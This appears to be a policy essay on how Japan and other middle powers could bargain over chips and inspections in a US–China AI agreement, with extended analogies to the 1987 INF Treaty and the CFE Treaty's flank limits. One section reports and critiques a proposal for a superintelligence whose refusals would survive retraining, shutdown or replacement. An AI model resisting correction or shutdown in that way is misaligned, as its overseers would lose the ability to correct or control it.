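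Taiwan could do far more damage, and sooner. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so one site took four and a half years even with the full cooperation of the company that knew how to build it. *L* would therefore be enormous for several years. But *k* is enormous too, because North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan depends on American weapons and perhaps on American forces to deter an invasion. A Taiwanese embargo is hard to imagine. Taiwan's government might more plausibly bargain over how soon TSMC moves its newest processes abroad, which it already regulates.

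South Korea's main asset is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. SK Hynix and Samsung made about four-fifths of it in 2025. The American company Micron made most of the rest and could expand, though a new memory factory takes two or three years to build and longer to reach full output. Withholding this memory would hurt South Korea's own economy, because semiconductors made up about a quarter of the country's exports in 2025.

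Japan has many smaller positions in the chip supply chain. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, make about half of the world's silicon wafers. Japan accounts for 29 percent of global sales of chipmaking equipment, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply and develop photoresist for extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Other companies could probably expand wafer production within a few years, but photoresist and the machines that apply it would take longer. Japan also has a lot to lose. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which according to Brookings leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction.

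Japan could also bargain with Beijing directly. China buys around 30 percent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment, and Japan has restricted 23 types of advanced equipment since July 2023. Tokyo could offer to relax some of these controls if China accepted limits on its use of AI in the region. The same condition applies, with China replacing the United States, and *c* may be lower because nobody has to compensate a third party. But Washington would object strongly, and China produces about 90 percent of the world's gallium, a metal that Japanese chipmakers need.

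China has shown that withholding can work on a large scale. It used its near-monopoly over critical minerals to retaliate in its tariff war with the United States, according to Reuters, and Washington has since been trying to find other sources. China could do this because it can withstand a great deal of American retaliation. Japan would find that much harder because it depends on the United States for its defence.

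### Sites, information and consent

Data-centre sites are easier to replace than chip factories. Kazakhstan, which has cheap electricity and critical minerals, agreed this year to a data-centre project involving Nvidia that could bring in as much as $10 billion, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). An American company that lost such a site could build elsewhere in a year or two if it found the power. The host would be left with half-empty buildings and a power supply without a customer. Most AI chips are in the United States anyway. A host has more leverage once it has physical control of the chips.

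Information about hidden chips may be worth more than sites. Barnett expects smuggled chips to be especially hard to trace, because they leave no formal sales records. He also warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban to keep some unmonitored. Singapore has customs records, and Japan watches Chinese military sites closely. The United States could build more satellites in a few years, but it can't replace another country's customs service. But Japan would hurt itself by keeping quiet about a hidden Chinese data centre, so it would do better to offer this kind of information than to threaten to withhold it. It could ask for a role in the inspections in return.

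Partner states can also give an agreement legitimacy. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, technologically capable middle powers can use their institutional credibility to mediate and certify. A state gives up little by mediating and even less by refusing, but if it refuses, Washington and Beijing could turn to another country within months.

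A state has more influence when it withholds its signature alongside others. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization had grown from 29 members to 38 by August 2026, so China and the United States evidently both care how many governments support them. If a large group of states denounced a treaty as a private bargain between the two, it would be harder to enforce against other countries.

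An agreement would change what these assets are worth. If companies could no longer train ever larger models, they would probably order fewer new chips, and a threat to withhold them would be less effective. But inspectors would need to follow every new chip from the factory. Barnett calls the concentration of the chip supply chain a "governance asset" because a few factories are much easier to monitor than many. Most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Their governments might therefore gain more by bargaining over inspectors' access than over deliveries, because the treaty could not work properly without that access and moving the factories elsewhere would take years.

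### Chips in exchange for access

An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, proposes a bolder use of supplies. It predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and that the United States will become economically and militarily dominant as a result. Until then, it argues, the United States needs its allies' help to beat China. Under its proposal, allies would keep supplying chips and equipment, and insist in return that their companies get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American ones and that their militaries get comparable access. If the United States refused, they would be willing to sell to China instead.

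The essay recommends that allies make a cut-off more harmful to the United States by hosting data centres for American AI companies, buying large stakes in those companies and using their models widely. Much later, allies could demand kill switches on data centres in the United States, which would let them destroy the centres if Washington withdrew access. In the model, a kill switch stops *L* from falling after the United States has replaced its suppliers. But an American president seems unlikely to accept one, and an American general seems unlikely to trust that China would never get hold of it.

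As a second stage, Forethought wants allies to demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The main objection, which the essay itself raises, is that a binding refusal would have to survive any American attempt to retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one, so the United States would have to give up control permanently. Verifying such a promise would be like predicting who would win a civil war. The essay also warns that allies lose leverage the longer they wait, so it recommends starting with more modest demands, such as openness about the rules that AI models in the American government follow. An agreement to limit AI could include such a demand.

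A recent case supports the worry about access by showing how suddenly it can end. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. The directive affected American customers too, so it wasn't a deliberate punishment of allies.

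The problem with the Forethought plan is *k*. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, said he expected that if allies tried to build their own frontier model, Washington would retaliate on unrelated matters, with tariffs or by cutting intelligence cooperation. He said no clever AI policy would solve this. A threat to supply China would surely provoke at least as much retaliation. Brookings opposes using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that allies want to avoid. It hopes that mutual dependence will encourage restraint on both sides. Such restraint may keep trade going, but it is unlikely to make Washington give Beijing something in return for a regional protection.

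Leicht recommends a milder bargain in which allies host computing power for American developers and get guaranteed access to their models in return. He distinguishes between rising prices, reduced supply and a complete cut-off, and concedes that importers cannot fully protect themselves against a cut-off. To prepare for one, he suggests secure domestic data centres for national-security work and, as a fallback, a somewhat weaker model from a close ally.

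An American agreement with China would weaken the Forethought plan further. The threat to sell to China works because the two leading powers are competing. Once they had agreed to limits and inspected each other's data centres, each would have less to fear from the other's suppliers, and the agreement would probably regulate those sales anyway. Several of the states concerned have also promised not to make such sales. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that Japan, South Korea and the other signatories of the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 agreed to help enforce each other's rules on sensitive technology. Allies that want to trade supplies for protection should therefore do so before Washington and Beijing reach an agreement.

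Partner states would also lose the option of building their own frontier model, because the MIRI draft treaty would make that illegal. Leicht told Reed that building one would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years and require some three million advanced chips, and he thought it probably wouldn't happen.

### A coalition of middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* was followed by a proposal from the same researchers for a treaty among middle powers to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued with dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions,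 up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The coalition is meant to correct both weaknesses of a single partner. Acting together increases *L*, since the United States can replace one supplier more easily than all of them. Acting together also spreads the retaliation, which reduces *k* for each member.

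The GDP threshold is easy to reach. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30 percent of world output at market exchange rates, but they have only about 9 percent of the world's people. Adding India alone would close the population gap. Without India, the coalition would need several large developing countries such as Indonesia, which is seeking benefits from both the American and Chinese blocs. These countries may care more about cheap access to AI than about stopping it, and they would want something in return for joining.

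Critics of the proposal doubt that the coalition would hold. The United States could offer one member an exemption and threaten another with tariffs, until leaving looked better than staying. The proposers accept that their first version did not deal with this, and suggest heavy penalties for defectors. They also think that leaders truly convinced of the danger would be hard to tempt. That is probably right, but few governments appear convinced yet. Timing is another weakness, because if leaders in Washington or Beijing believed that superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept enormous economic losses to reach it first.

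Because the proposal aims to stop superintelligence everywhere, it would also do little about regional threats to partner states, such as the one existing Chinese models pose to Japan. The members could use the same joint pressure to demand regional protections, but they would first have to agree on whose region to prioritize. Poland, for example, would be unlikely to accept a trade war with the United States over the Sea of Japan.

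### Relying on one patron

Most American allies currently stay close to Washington and hope that it will look after them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". It can succeed only if the United States develops superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rivals, and then respects the sovereignty of allies that could no longer resist it. If each of these four conditions independently had a 70 percent chance of being met, the wager would succeed about 24 percent of the time.

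But that figure makes relying on a patron look worse than it is, because a war between the superpowers or a loss of control over superintelligence would probably ruin Japan whichever strategy it chose. The case against relying on a patron must rest mainly on the risks that Japan chooses the loser or that the winner betrays it. That case also depends on AI becoming powerful enough to give one state permanent dominance.

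Chatham House, a British think tank, gives a more favourable account of alignment with a superpower, in which junior partners get the best technology quickly without paying to develop it. For states facing acute security threats, alignment can be the most rational choice, although it leaves them few options if the superpower's priorities change. On this view, the United Arab Emirates is a valued partner of the United States rather than a vassal, partly because its investments help to extend American influence.

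An agreement between the leading powers would remove some of the wager's risks, because nobody would be racing to superintelligence. Japan would still be taking a risk, though a less frightening one, by relying on Washington to speak for it in the negotiations. In the model, an ally that has ruled out withholding anything has set *L* to zero, so it gets a protection only if the United States wants to give one.

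### Whether allies would simply follow

The United States has considered making countries choose between its AI coalition and China's framework. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. The draft told them to "choose deliberately" and said that they could not combine membership in Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official said that countries which also joined China's framework would be excluded from the American coalition. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when Washington would send it or whether it might still change.

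The draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that the draft's wording is broad enough to cover a coalition of middle powers that has nothing to do with China. If the United States read it that way, Japan could lose its place in Pax Silica for joining the kind of group that would give it more bargaining power.

The letter was never sent, so it is weak evidence of policy, but the State Department has since taken a similar position in public. In October it said that countries "can't be trusted partners" in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that promote a competing vision, according to Daily Excelsior's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. The word "substantively" leaves some room for limited engagement with those initiatives.

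Kazakhstan joined both the American and Chinese AI coalitions within three weeks because it wants technology from both superpowers and a say in the rules, as RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains. It was still in both in late October, partly because expelling it would reduce the United States' access to minerals it wants and might push Kazakhstan closer to China. Singapore was also considering joining China's organisation, according to The Korea Times, although it then signed the San Francisco Declaration in November.

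Some proposals for limiting AI assume that the major powers can bring their allies into an agreement. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, thinks an agreement could plausibly start with the United States and China, "with each bringing in their respective allies". He recognises that this would be harder if more countries developed advanced AI or if fewer were clearly aligned with either power. Kazakhstan's behaviour suggests that clear alignment is already becoming less common, at least among states that have never depended on a single patron.

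The assumption that allies would sign is more plausible for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They depend on American chips and defence, and under the MIRI draft they would lose access to new chips if they stayed out. But if Washington can count on their signatures, it doesn't need to offer them a protection in return, so they have less power to ask for one.

The leading powers, however, would need partner states to enforce the treaty as well as sign it. Japanese customs officers, for example, could search chip shipments thoroughly or do just enough to satisfy the treaty. Doing the minimum would harm Japan far less than an embargo would, and Washington would have trouble proving that it was deliberate.

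## Making the limit global: Japan and the 1987 missile treaty

Japan has won a regional protection from Washington before, mostly by persuasion. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. For much of the negotiation, they had discussed removing these missiles from Europe while leaving some in Soviet Asia, within range of Japan. The final treaty applied everywhere, so the Soviet Union could not comply by moving missiles from one region to another.

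### The missile and the plan to move it

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in 1976. Each missile could carry three nuclear warheads about 5,000 km, and its crew could move it by truck. In *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), from ADST's American archive of diplomats' recollections, the US negotiator Maynard Glitman cites an estimate that SS-20s could reach 62 percent of the world's population.

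NATO decided in 1979 to base 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel them if Moscow scrapped its own missiles of this kind. *Reagan's Zero Option* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2013) reprints the proposal, which covered every Soviet SS-20 missile, including those in Asia. So a global ban was American policy before Japan campaigned for one, and Japan's task was to stop Washington from settling for less.

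By February 1986 the Soviet Union had 1,323 warheads on these missiles and the United States had 236, all in Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Reagan Seeks Mid-Range Missile Ban in Europe, Asia*. At three warheads per missile, the Soviet warheads were on 441 SS-20s. American planners estimated that halving the Asian force would leave about 85 missiles, which implies that roughly 170 were in Asia and 270 faced Europe.

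In early 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov proposed reducing the force facing Europe by moving missiles to Siberia. In March, Reagan was inclined to accept. The move would have reduced the number of missiles facing Western Europe, though they could be moved back, and increased the number facing Japan.

Japan reacted quickly. By 1 February its foreign ministry had drawn up a position to put to Moscow, and on 17 March it sent instructions on the subject to Japanese ambassadors in Washington and five European capitals. In May, Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone raised the matter at the summit of seven leading industrial democracies in Williamsburg, Virginia.

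The summit's security statement said that American missiles would go into Europe on schedule if the talks failed. Japan was not a member of NATO and would host none of the missiles, so it could have stayed out of the argument. But Nakasone backed the deployments and, according to TIME's *Japan*, suggested a sentence for the statement. The sentence appears in Reagan's *Williamsburg Economic Summit Conference Statement on Security Issues*. It calls the security of the seven countries "indivisible" and says they must approach it "on a global basis". The Institute of Geoeconomics' *What Japan can learn from a leader's diplomacy four decades ago* says the French president, François Mitterrand, made a concession in response to Nakasone's eagerness.

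The sentence's effect is unclear. Moscow did not carry out the transfer, and some historians credit the unity shown at Williamsburg. But Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks that November, so the proposal would have lapsed anyway. Glitman also recalls the Soviet Union building more and more new bases in the east. Yoshida (2022), in *ウィリアムズバーグ・サミットへの道程* (*The Road to the Williamsburg Summit*), cautions that the wording's effect still needs testing.

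Nakasone now at least had a text he could cite to his allies. When Reagan visited Tokyo in November 1983, Nakasone announced that the two leaders had reconfirmed that the talks should not proceed "at the sacrifice of the Asian region" (Reagan Library, 1983).

### Seventeen days in February 1986

The problem returned in January 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The first stage of his plan would eliminate American and Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe but not in Asia.

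The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 210* (1986), dated 4 February, sets out Reagan's tentative answer. The United States still preferred a global ban, but since Moscow refused one, Washington would propose zero missiles in Europe and a cut of at least half in Asia, with the rest to follow. The directive also ordered consultations with European and Asian allies before the proposal went to Moscow. Paul Nitze travelled to Europe as Reagan's envoy, and Edward Rowny to Asia.

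*Nakasone gov't in 80s feared loss of 'nuclear umbrella'* (2018), an article in the left-wing news service Japan Press Weekly, summarises Japan's side of the exchange from declassified records. Reagan described the plan to Nakasone in a letter of 6 February. Four days later Nakasone replied that the plan might weaken confidence in the American nuclear deterrent. The same day, the foreign ministry told its ambassador in Washington to press for zero SS-20s in Asia.

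Besides the threat from the missiles themselves, the ministry worried that if some SS-20s stayed in Asia, Moscow could later offer to remove them in exchange for the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons around Japan, such as the cruise missiles on US Navy ships. Japan would then lose part of its own protection in return for the removal of a Soviet threat. The ministry also feared that such a negotiation would expose secret agreements under which American nuclear weapons had entered Japan.

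Besides objecting, the Japanese government made a counter-proposal, which appears to have been zero SS-20s in both Europe and the Far East, with any remaining missiles confined to existing bases in the central Soviet Union. *Summarizing the INF Options* (1986), an American options paper of 19 February, sets out a plan of this kind and calls it responsive to Japanese "concern and suggestions". The plan would have left 81 to 90 missiles at Novosibirsk and Barnaul.

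Tokyo is about 4,800 km from Novosibirsk, so those missiles could still have reached it. The plan would have treated Japan and Europe equally, but it would not have made Japan much safer than Reagan's plan would have. American officials saw this weakness, and the options paper calls the central location a "figleaf".

Rowny's own report, dated 14 February and included in the White House's *Allied Views on a Response to Gorbachev* (1986), instead recommended restating the goal of global zero and proposing an interim cut of 80 percent in Soviet warheads, with no limits on where Moscow could put the rest. This sounded fairer to Japan than Reagan's original plan, but its worst case was slightly worse. Moscow could have put all of the remaining warheads, about 265, in Asia, while Reagan's plan would have left about 255 there.

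Reagan went further than his envoy's written advice. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 214* (1986), dated 21 February, replaced the earlier missile plan with a path to global zero:

1. By the end of 1987, each side would have no more than 140 launchers in Europe, and the Soviet Union would make proportionate cuts in Asia.
2. Within another year, both sides would halve what remained in each region.
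3. By the end of 1989, they would eliminate the whole category.

The directive also allowed negotiators to consider removing missiles from Europe and the Far East together, somewhat before the rest of the world. This option seems to draw on the Japanese counter-proposal, but as a step towards zero rather than a substitute for it. Reagan wrote to Nakasone the next day to tell him of the change.

### From Reykjavik to zero

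The promise lasted less than eight months as a negotiating position. When Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986, their experts agreed overnight on zero missiles in Europe, but the Soviet side would not reduce its missiles in Asia at all, according to an American participant's account in ADST's *From Start to Finish* (2022). The next day Reagan said he could accept a ceiling of 100 warheads in Asia, with the United States allowed the same number on its own territory. The outcome surprised Glitman, who had expected proportional cuts in the two regions.

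A limit of one hundred warheads would have cut the number the Soviet Union had in Asia by about 80 percent. It would also have protected Europe completely but Japan only partially, which Nakasone had objected to in February. The summit then collapsed over Reagan's missile defence programme, and no agreement took effect.

Washington had little to trade for the last 100. It had no missiles of this class in Asia, and when Glitman explored putting some in Alaska, he found little support. Nakasone tried to make the threat believable. At the Venice summit in June 1987, he endorsed deployment on American soil as a counterweight to the Asian SS-20s, according to *The Japan–U.S. Alliance and Nuclear Disarmament* (2011).

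Glitman found a better argument in Gorbachev's foreign policy, which was courting Asian governments, above all China's. He told his Soviet counterpart that keeping 100 warheads in Asia and none in Europe looked like favouring Europe. On 22 July the Indonesian newspaper Merdeka published an interview in which Gorbachev accepted global zero, and Soviet negotiators presented the proposal in Geneva the next day.

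Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December. The two countries went on to destroy 2,692 missiles. The main proposals along the way would have left these numbers of Soviet warheads:

| Date | Proposal | Facing Europe | In Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan's zero option | 0 | 0 |
| Early 1983 | Andropov's transfer | Fewer | More |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev's first stage | 0 | No limit |
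| 4 February 1986 | Reagan's tentative plan | 0 | About 255, later 0 |
| February 1986 | Japan's apparent counter-proposal | 0 | 0 in the Far East, up to 270 in the central Soviet Union |
| 21 February 1986 | Reagan's revised plan | 0 by the end of 1989 | 0 by the end of 1989 |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik formula | 0 | 100 |
| July 1987 | Gorbachev's acceptance | 0 | 0 |

### How much Japan's objection mattered

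*America and Japan in a Post-INF World* (Takahashi and Sayers, 2019) calls Japan's intervention "instrumental" in the global ban. In an oral history for the US Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny recalls returning from Tokyo to tell Reagan how firmly the Japanese opposed leaving missiles in Asia, and finding that Nakasone had already cabled. In his account, Reagan said, "Then that's what we'll do," and overruled Secretary of State George Shultz, who objected that the talks were going well and that insisting on global zero would jeopardise the agreement.

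The documents support the outline of this story. Reagan changed the plan within days of hearing from Nakasone, and the second directive attributes the change to the consultations. But Rowny was describing his own success years later, and he mistakenly puts a June 1987 conference before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. He also leaves out that his own report had suggested an interim deal without regional limits.

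European allies also objected to the first plan, and the options paper lists several of their concerns. Some governments feared that removing American missiles from Europe would separate its defence from that of the United States. Leaders who had done themselves great political harm by accepting missiles would look foolish. Soviet crews could also drive the remaining SS-20s back within range of all of NATO. The paper warns that Asians would feel less important than Europeans, but this is one drawback among many.

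A global position also suited American officials who didn't want a quick agreement. Moscow had refused global zero since 1981, so proposing it again was unlikely to produce a treaty. Gorbachev suspected something like this. In April 1986 he complained to visiting members of Congress that Washington was choosing to "hide behind the opinions of its allies", Japan included, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). His complaint concerned the American response to his whole programme, not just the Asian missiles. Still, a partner's objection has more influence when officials already want a reason to delay.

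Why Moscow agreed is a separate question, but verification gave both sides one reason to prefer a total ban. Glitman points out that if a treaty allows 100 missiles, inspectors who find one have to work out whether it is the 101st, whereas under a total ban any missile they find is a violation. This explanation overlaps with the Japanese one, because Japan also used the verification argument. Rowny says that Japanese and Chinese diplomats in Moscow avoided pleading for their own safety and instead warned that the US Senate would doubt a treaty that was hard to verify, and that mobile missiles in Asia could be moved back to threaten Europe.

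China probably mattered more to Moscow than Japan did. One Soviet general gave Glitman the impression that fear of China would be a factor in whether, and how far, the Soviet Union cut its Asian force. Better relations with China would reduce that fear, and giving up the missiles would help improve them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty* reports that Rowny credited China, Japan and South Korea at a press conference in Beijing in December 1987. He said Soviet officials had told the Americans that the three countries' approaches "had some effect". This was a polite thing to say in Beijing, but it matches what he recalled later.

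Gorbachev also badly wanted the American Pershing II missiles out of West Germany because they could hit Soviet targets within about fifteen minutes. He wrote in his memoirs that the treaty "removed a pistol held to our head" (quoted in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021). This explains why he wanted a treaty but not why he gave up the last 100 warheads in Asia, since the Reykjavik formula would already have removed the Pershings from Europe. His Asian diplomacy and the relative ease of verifying a total ban better explain that last step.

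Japan very likely helped change what Washington proposed in February 1986. If Reagan had offered to leave half the Asian missiles in place, Gorbachev could have accepted, and the demand for zero would have been much harder to revive. There is much less evidence that Japan changed Gorbachev's mind in 1987.

Shultz's worry that global zero would prevent an agreement was reasonable, though it turned out to be wrong. Gorbachev accepted global zero because he wanted an agreement and had decided that good relations with Asia were worth more to him than a small missile force there. A Soviet leader who valued those missiles more might have kept refusing, and Reagan would have had to choose between protecting Japan and getting the treaty. When he came close to that choice at Reykjavik, he was willing to leave 100 Soviet warheads in Asia.

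### What other partners could copy

Japan's objection succeeded in large part because of its timing. Japan objected in February 1986, while the American plan was still tentative, so Reagan could change it without withdrawing anything he had offered Moscow. At Reykjavik, by contrast, the formula took shape in a weekend, and an ally can hardly influence a proposal that two leaders improvise overnight. Partner states should worry about this with AI, because Trump and Xi have mostly dealt with the subject in person, and Trump announced their "joint guardrails" only after they had met. Tokyo would be wise to tell Washington, before there is a draft, what it could not accept.

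Japan also proposed an alternative that, though flawed, gave officials a concrete way to treat Europe and Asia alike. The revised plan kept the idea of clearing missiles from both regions together. In AI negotiations, a partner state would need to propose treaty language with thresholds and a method of inspection, because a general request to consider its security is easy to accept and then ignore.

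At Williamsburg, Nakasone made the Asian missiles a matter of Western unity, so a deal at Japan's expense would contradict a statement that Reagan and the Europeans had endorsed. This worked because European governments had their own reasons to distrust a regional deal. A Japanese government worried about Chinese AI could look for similar shared interests. Australia and South Korea have similar worries about cyberattacks, and European companies would suffer if an attack stopped production at Japanese suppliers.

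In return, Japan backed NATO's missiles. This was a real concession from the leader of a country with strong anti-nuclear feelings, and it came when European governments needed help against protests at home. Japan has now signed the San Francisco Declaration without any publicly known promise about a future agreement with China. It would have been better to ask for one before signing, but Japan can still offer its cooperation on inspections and export controls.

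Luck also helped, in a way others can't copy. The United States had no medium-range missiles in Asia, so extending the ban there didn't require it to remove any deployed weapons, only to give up the option of building some.

### Global scope applied to AI

A global limit on AI would raise problems of counting, location, copying and obsolescence that the missile treaty avoided.

The biggest difference from the missile case is location, and for training it works in the partners' favour. An SS-20 in Siberia could threaten Japan but not Washington, whereas a model trained there could be used against either. If the United States and China banned large training runs only on their own territory, their companies could still carry them out on rented chips in Malaysia or Brazil. The leading powers would therefore have selfish reasons to make a training cap nearly global, and Japan wouldn't need to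 use much of its influence to persuade them.

The case for a global limit is stronger for AI than for missiles because trained models can be copied. A missile treaty that covered 95 percent of the world's launchers would remove most of the danger, since a launcher outside the treaty carries only its own warheads. A training cap that covered 95 percent of the world's AI chips might remove very little of the danger, because a single large data centre outside the cap could train a model far beyond the limit and publish it for everyone to copy.

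But global coverage of data centres would not protect Japan the way global coverage of missiles did. Once the Soviet Union had destroyed its SS-20s, it could not fire them at anyone. Under a training cap, China would keep its existing models and most of its chips, and could use them against any country. The agreement would therefore have to limit training everywhere and, separately, limit the use of models to attack any country.

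The AI version of the Reykjavik formula would therefore be a promise that protects only some countries' targets. Washington and Beijing might promise not to use AI to attack *each other's* power grids and hospitals, which would not cover Japan's. Changing "each other's" to "any state's" would be the equivalent of global zero. Negotiators could make the change quickly, and a partner that saw the draft early could ask for it.

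A promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks against any state would, however, require the United States to give up more than the missile ban did, since it may want to keep the option of using them against Iran or North Korea. China could also sign and then attack through criminal groups, because there is nothing to count to verify compliance. A breach would at least give Japan's allies an agreed reason to respond.

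The verification argument from 1987 applies only in part to AI. A ban on training runs above a fixed size keeps the advantage of a limit of zero, because any such run that inspectors find is a violation. A limit on military inference would lack this advantage. Hospitals and banks need AI chips too, so no government will agree to have none. If the limit were, say, 50,000 chips for military use, inspectors would face Glitman's problem of the 101st missile, since finding one military chip would not show that the limit had been exceeded. The problem would be worse with chips because they could switch from civilian to military work overnight.

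A training cap also loses force as algorithms improve, unlike the treaty's range limit, which covers a 1,000 km missile whatever year it is built. Global coverage doesn't slow this decline, but it does mean the cap weakens at roughly the same rate everywhere, so Japan would at least not be the only country exposed.

A global cap on AI training would also apply to Japan itself. Japan was not a party to the 1987 treaty and took on no duties under it, so it benefited from a global ban while contributing only diplomatic support. A training cap would bind Japanese companies and universities and require Japan to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Those restrictions may well be worth accepting, but any partner that asks for a global AI limit would face similar ones.

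### The state outside the treaty

The INF Treaty applied worldwide, but it bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. China, which was not bound by it, built missiles of the kind the treaty banned.

*Nuclear arms control in a post-INF Treaty period* (Tosaki, 2019) cites a US government commission's figure of more than 2,000 Chinese missiles, 95 percent of them in the class the treaty banned. Takahashi and Sayers estimate 1,400 to 1,800. Many of these have fairly short ranges and mainly threaten Taiwan, so the 400 to 600 that can fly at least 1,000 km are more relevant to Japan. This is still several times the number of SS-20s in Asia in 1986, though most of the Chinese missiles would probably carry conventional warheads.

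The treaty didn't cause this build-up, since China had its own reasons for wanting the missiles. But until the treaty ended in 2019, it stopped the United States from responding with ground-launched missiles of its own. American forces had to rely on ships and aircraft, which cost more and carry fewer missiles at a time. Takahashi and Sayers argue that the failing treaty put the burden on Asia, as Nakasone had feared a partial treaty would.

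China refused repeated requests to join the treaty. The missiles it banned are among China's most useful weapons against American bases, and the United States had few of the same kind to give up. Tosaki quotes one critic who found no sign that Washington had ever discussed what it might offer in return. A state outside an AI agreement could reason the same way if AI were its best chance of catching up with stronger rivals.

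China built its missile force over three decades, but a country outside an AI agreement could become dangerous much faster. If the leading powers stopped, the next developer might reach their level in a couple of years, by the estimate in the MIRI draft treaty, and it could start from published models. However, members of the agreement could deny an outsider the hardware for large training runs, because so few countries make advanced AI chips. Nobody had a similar tool against China's missiles. The outsider would be left with open-weight models and whatever chips it already had or could smuggle.

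The embargo would work less well against a country that can make its own AI chips, and China is the main such country outside the American alliance system. If the United States stopped trying to include China and agreed on a cap only with its allies, Japan would be in much the same position as in 2019, when it faced a growing Chinese missile force that the United States had promised not to match.

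## Regional ceilings and protected zones

A *regional ceiling* is a limit that applies inside a defined area, within or beside an overall limit. Norway and Turkey wanted one for the areas nearest to them in the talks that led to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which covered tanks and other weapons. Japan, by contrast, benefited from the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because its terms applied everywhere. Other agreements have frozen military bases on listed islands, or asked outside powers never to use nuclear weapons against the members of a zone.

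### Tanks on the edges of Europe

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact wanted above all to rule out a surprise attack through Germany, so their talks concentrated on forces in Central Europe. Norway and Turkey bordered the Soviet Union at opposite ends of NATO. Their governments feared that the Soviet Union would move divisions from Germany to areas near their borders, and they pressed for a separate limit on forces there.

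The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris in November 1990, set regional ceilings for the flanks in Article V. The article's stated purpose, in the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, is that no member should become less secure at any point. The flanks covered Norway, Iceland, Greece, Bulgaria, Romania, part of Turkey and four Soviet military districts, from Leningrad in the north to the Caucasus in the south.

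| Limit for each alliance | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, from the Atlantic to the Urals | 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Outside the flanks | 15,300 | 24,100 | 14,000 |
| On the flanks, in active units | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |
| Temporary extra on the flanks | 459 | 723 | 420 |
| Share of the extra that any one country could host | 153 | 241 | 140 |

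The flank ceilings were the overall limits minus the limits for everywhere else, so for tanks 20,000 − 15,300 = 4,700. Within the rest of Europe, a stricter limit of 7,500 active tanks applied to a group of seven countries that included Germany and Poland. An alliance that kept fewer than 7,500 there could station the difference further back, but couldn't add it to the flanks.

The ceilings applied to both alliances, so Norway and Turkey also accepted a limit on the forces that could defend them. Turkey reduced the effect of this limit by keeping its south-east, which faces Syria and Iraq, outside the treaty area.

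Moscow found ways around the treaty's geographic limits even before it took effect. The Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. This was good for Europe but less clearly good for Asia, although many of the weapons rusted in the open. Moscow also transferred three army divisions to the navy as "coastal defence" and claimed that their tanks no longer counted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, an analysis of the counting rules, explains that this claim was weak because the rules cover every tank in the area unless it meets a listed exception, whatever a government calls the unit that holds it. Moscow gave way in 1991, after other governments held up ratification.

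After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states met in Tashkent in May 1992 and divided the Soviet allowances among themselves, as RFE/RL (2023), the American-funded broadcaster, recounts. Russia could keep only 700 tanks and 580 armoured vehicles in active units on the flanks, which covered about half of its European territory. Russian generals objected that the limits suited a country that no longer existed. The Caucasus, once well inside the Soviet Union's defences, was now Russia's most unstable border. In December 1994 Russia went to war in Chechnya, inside the flank zone.

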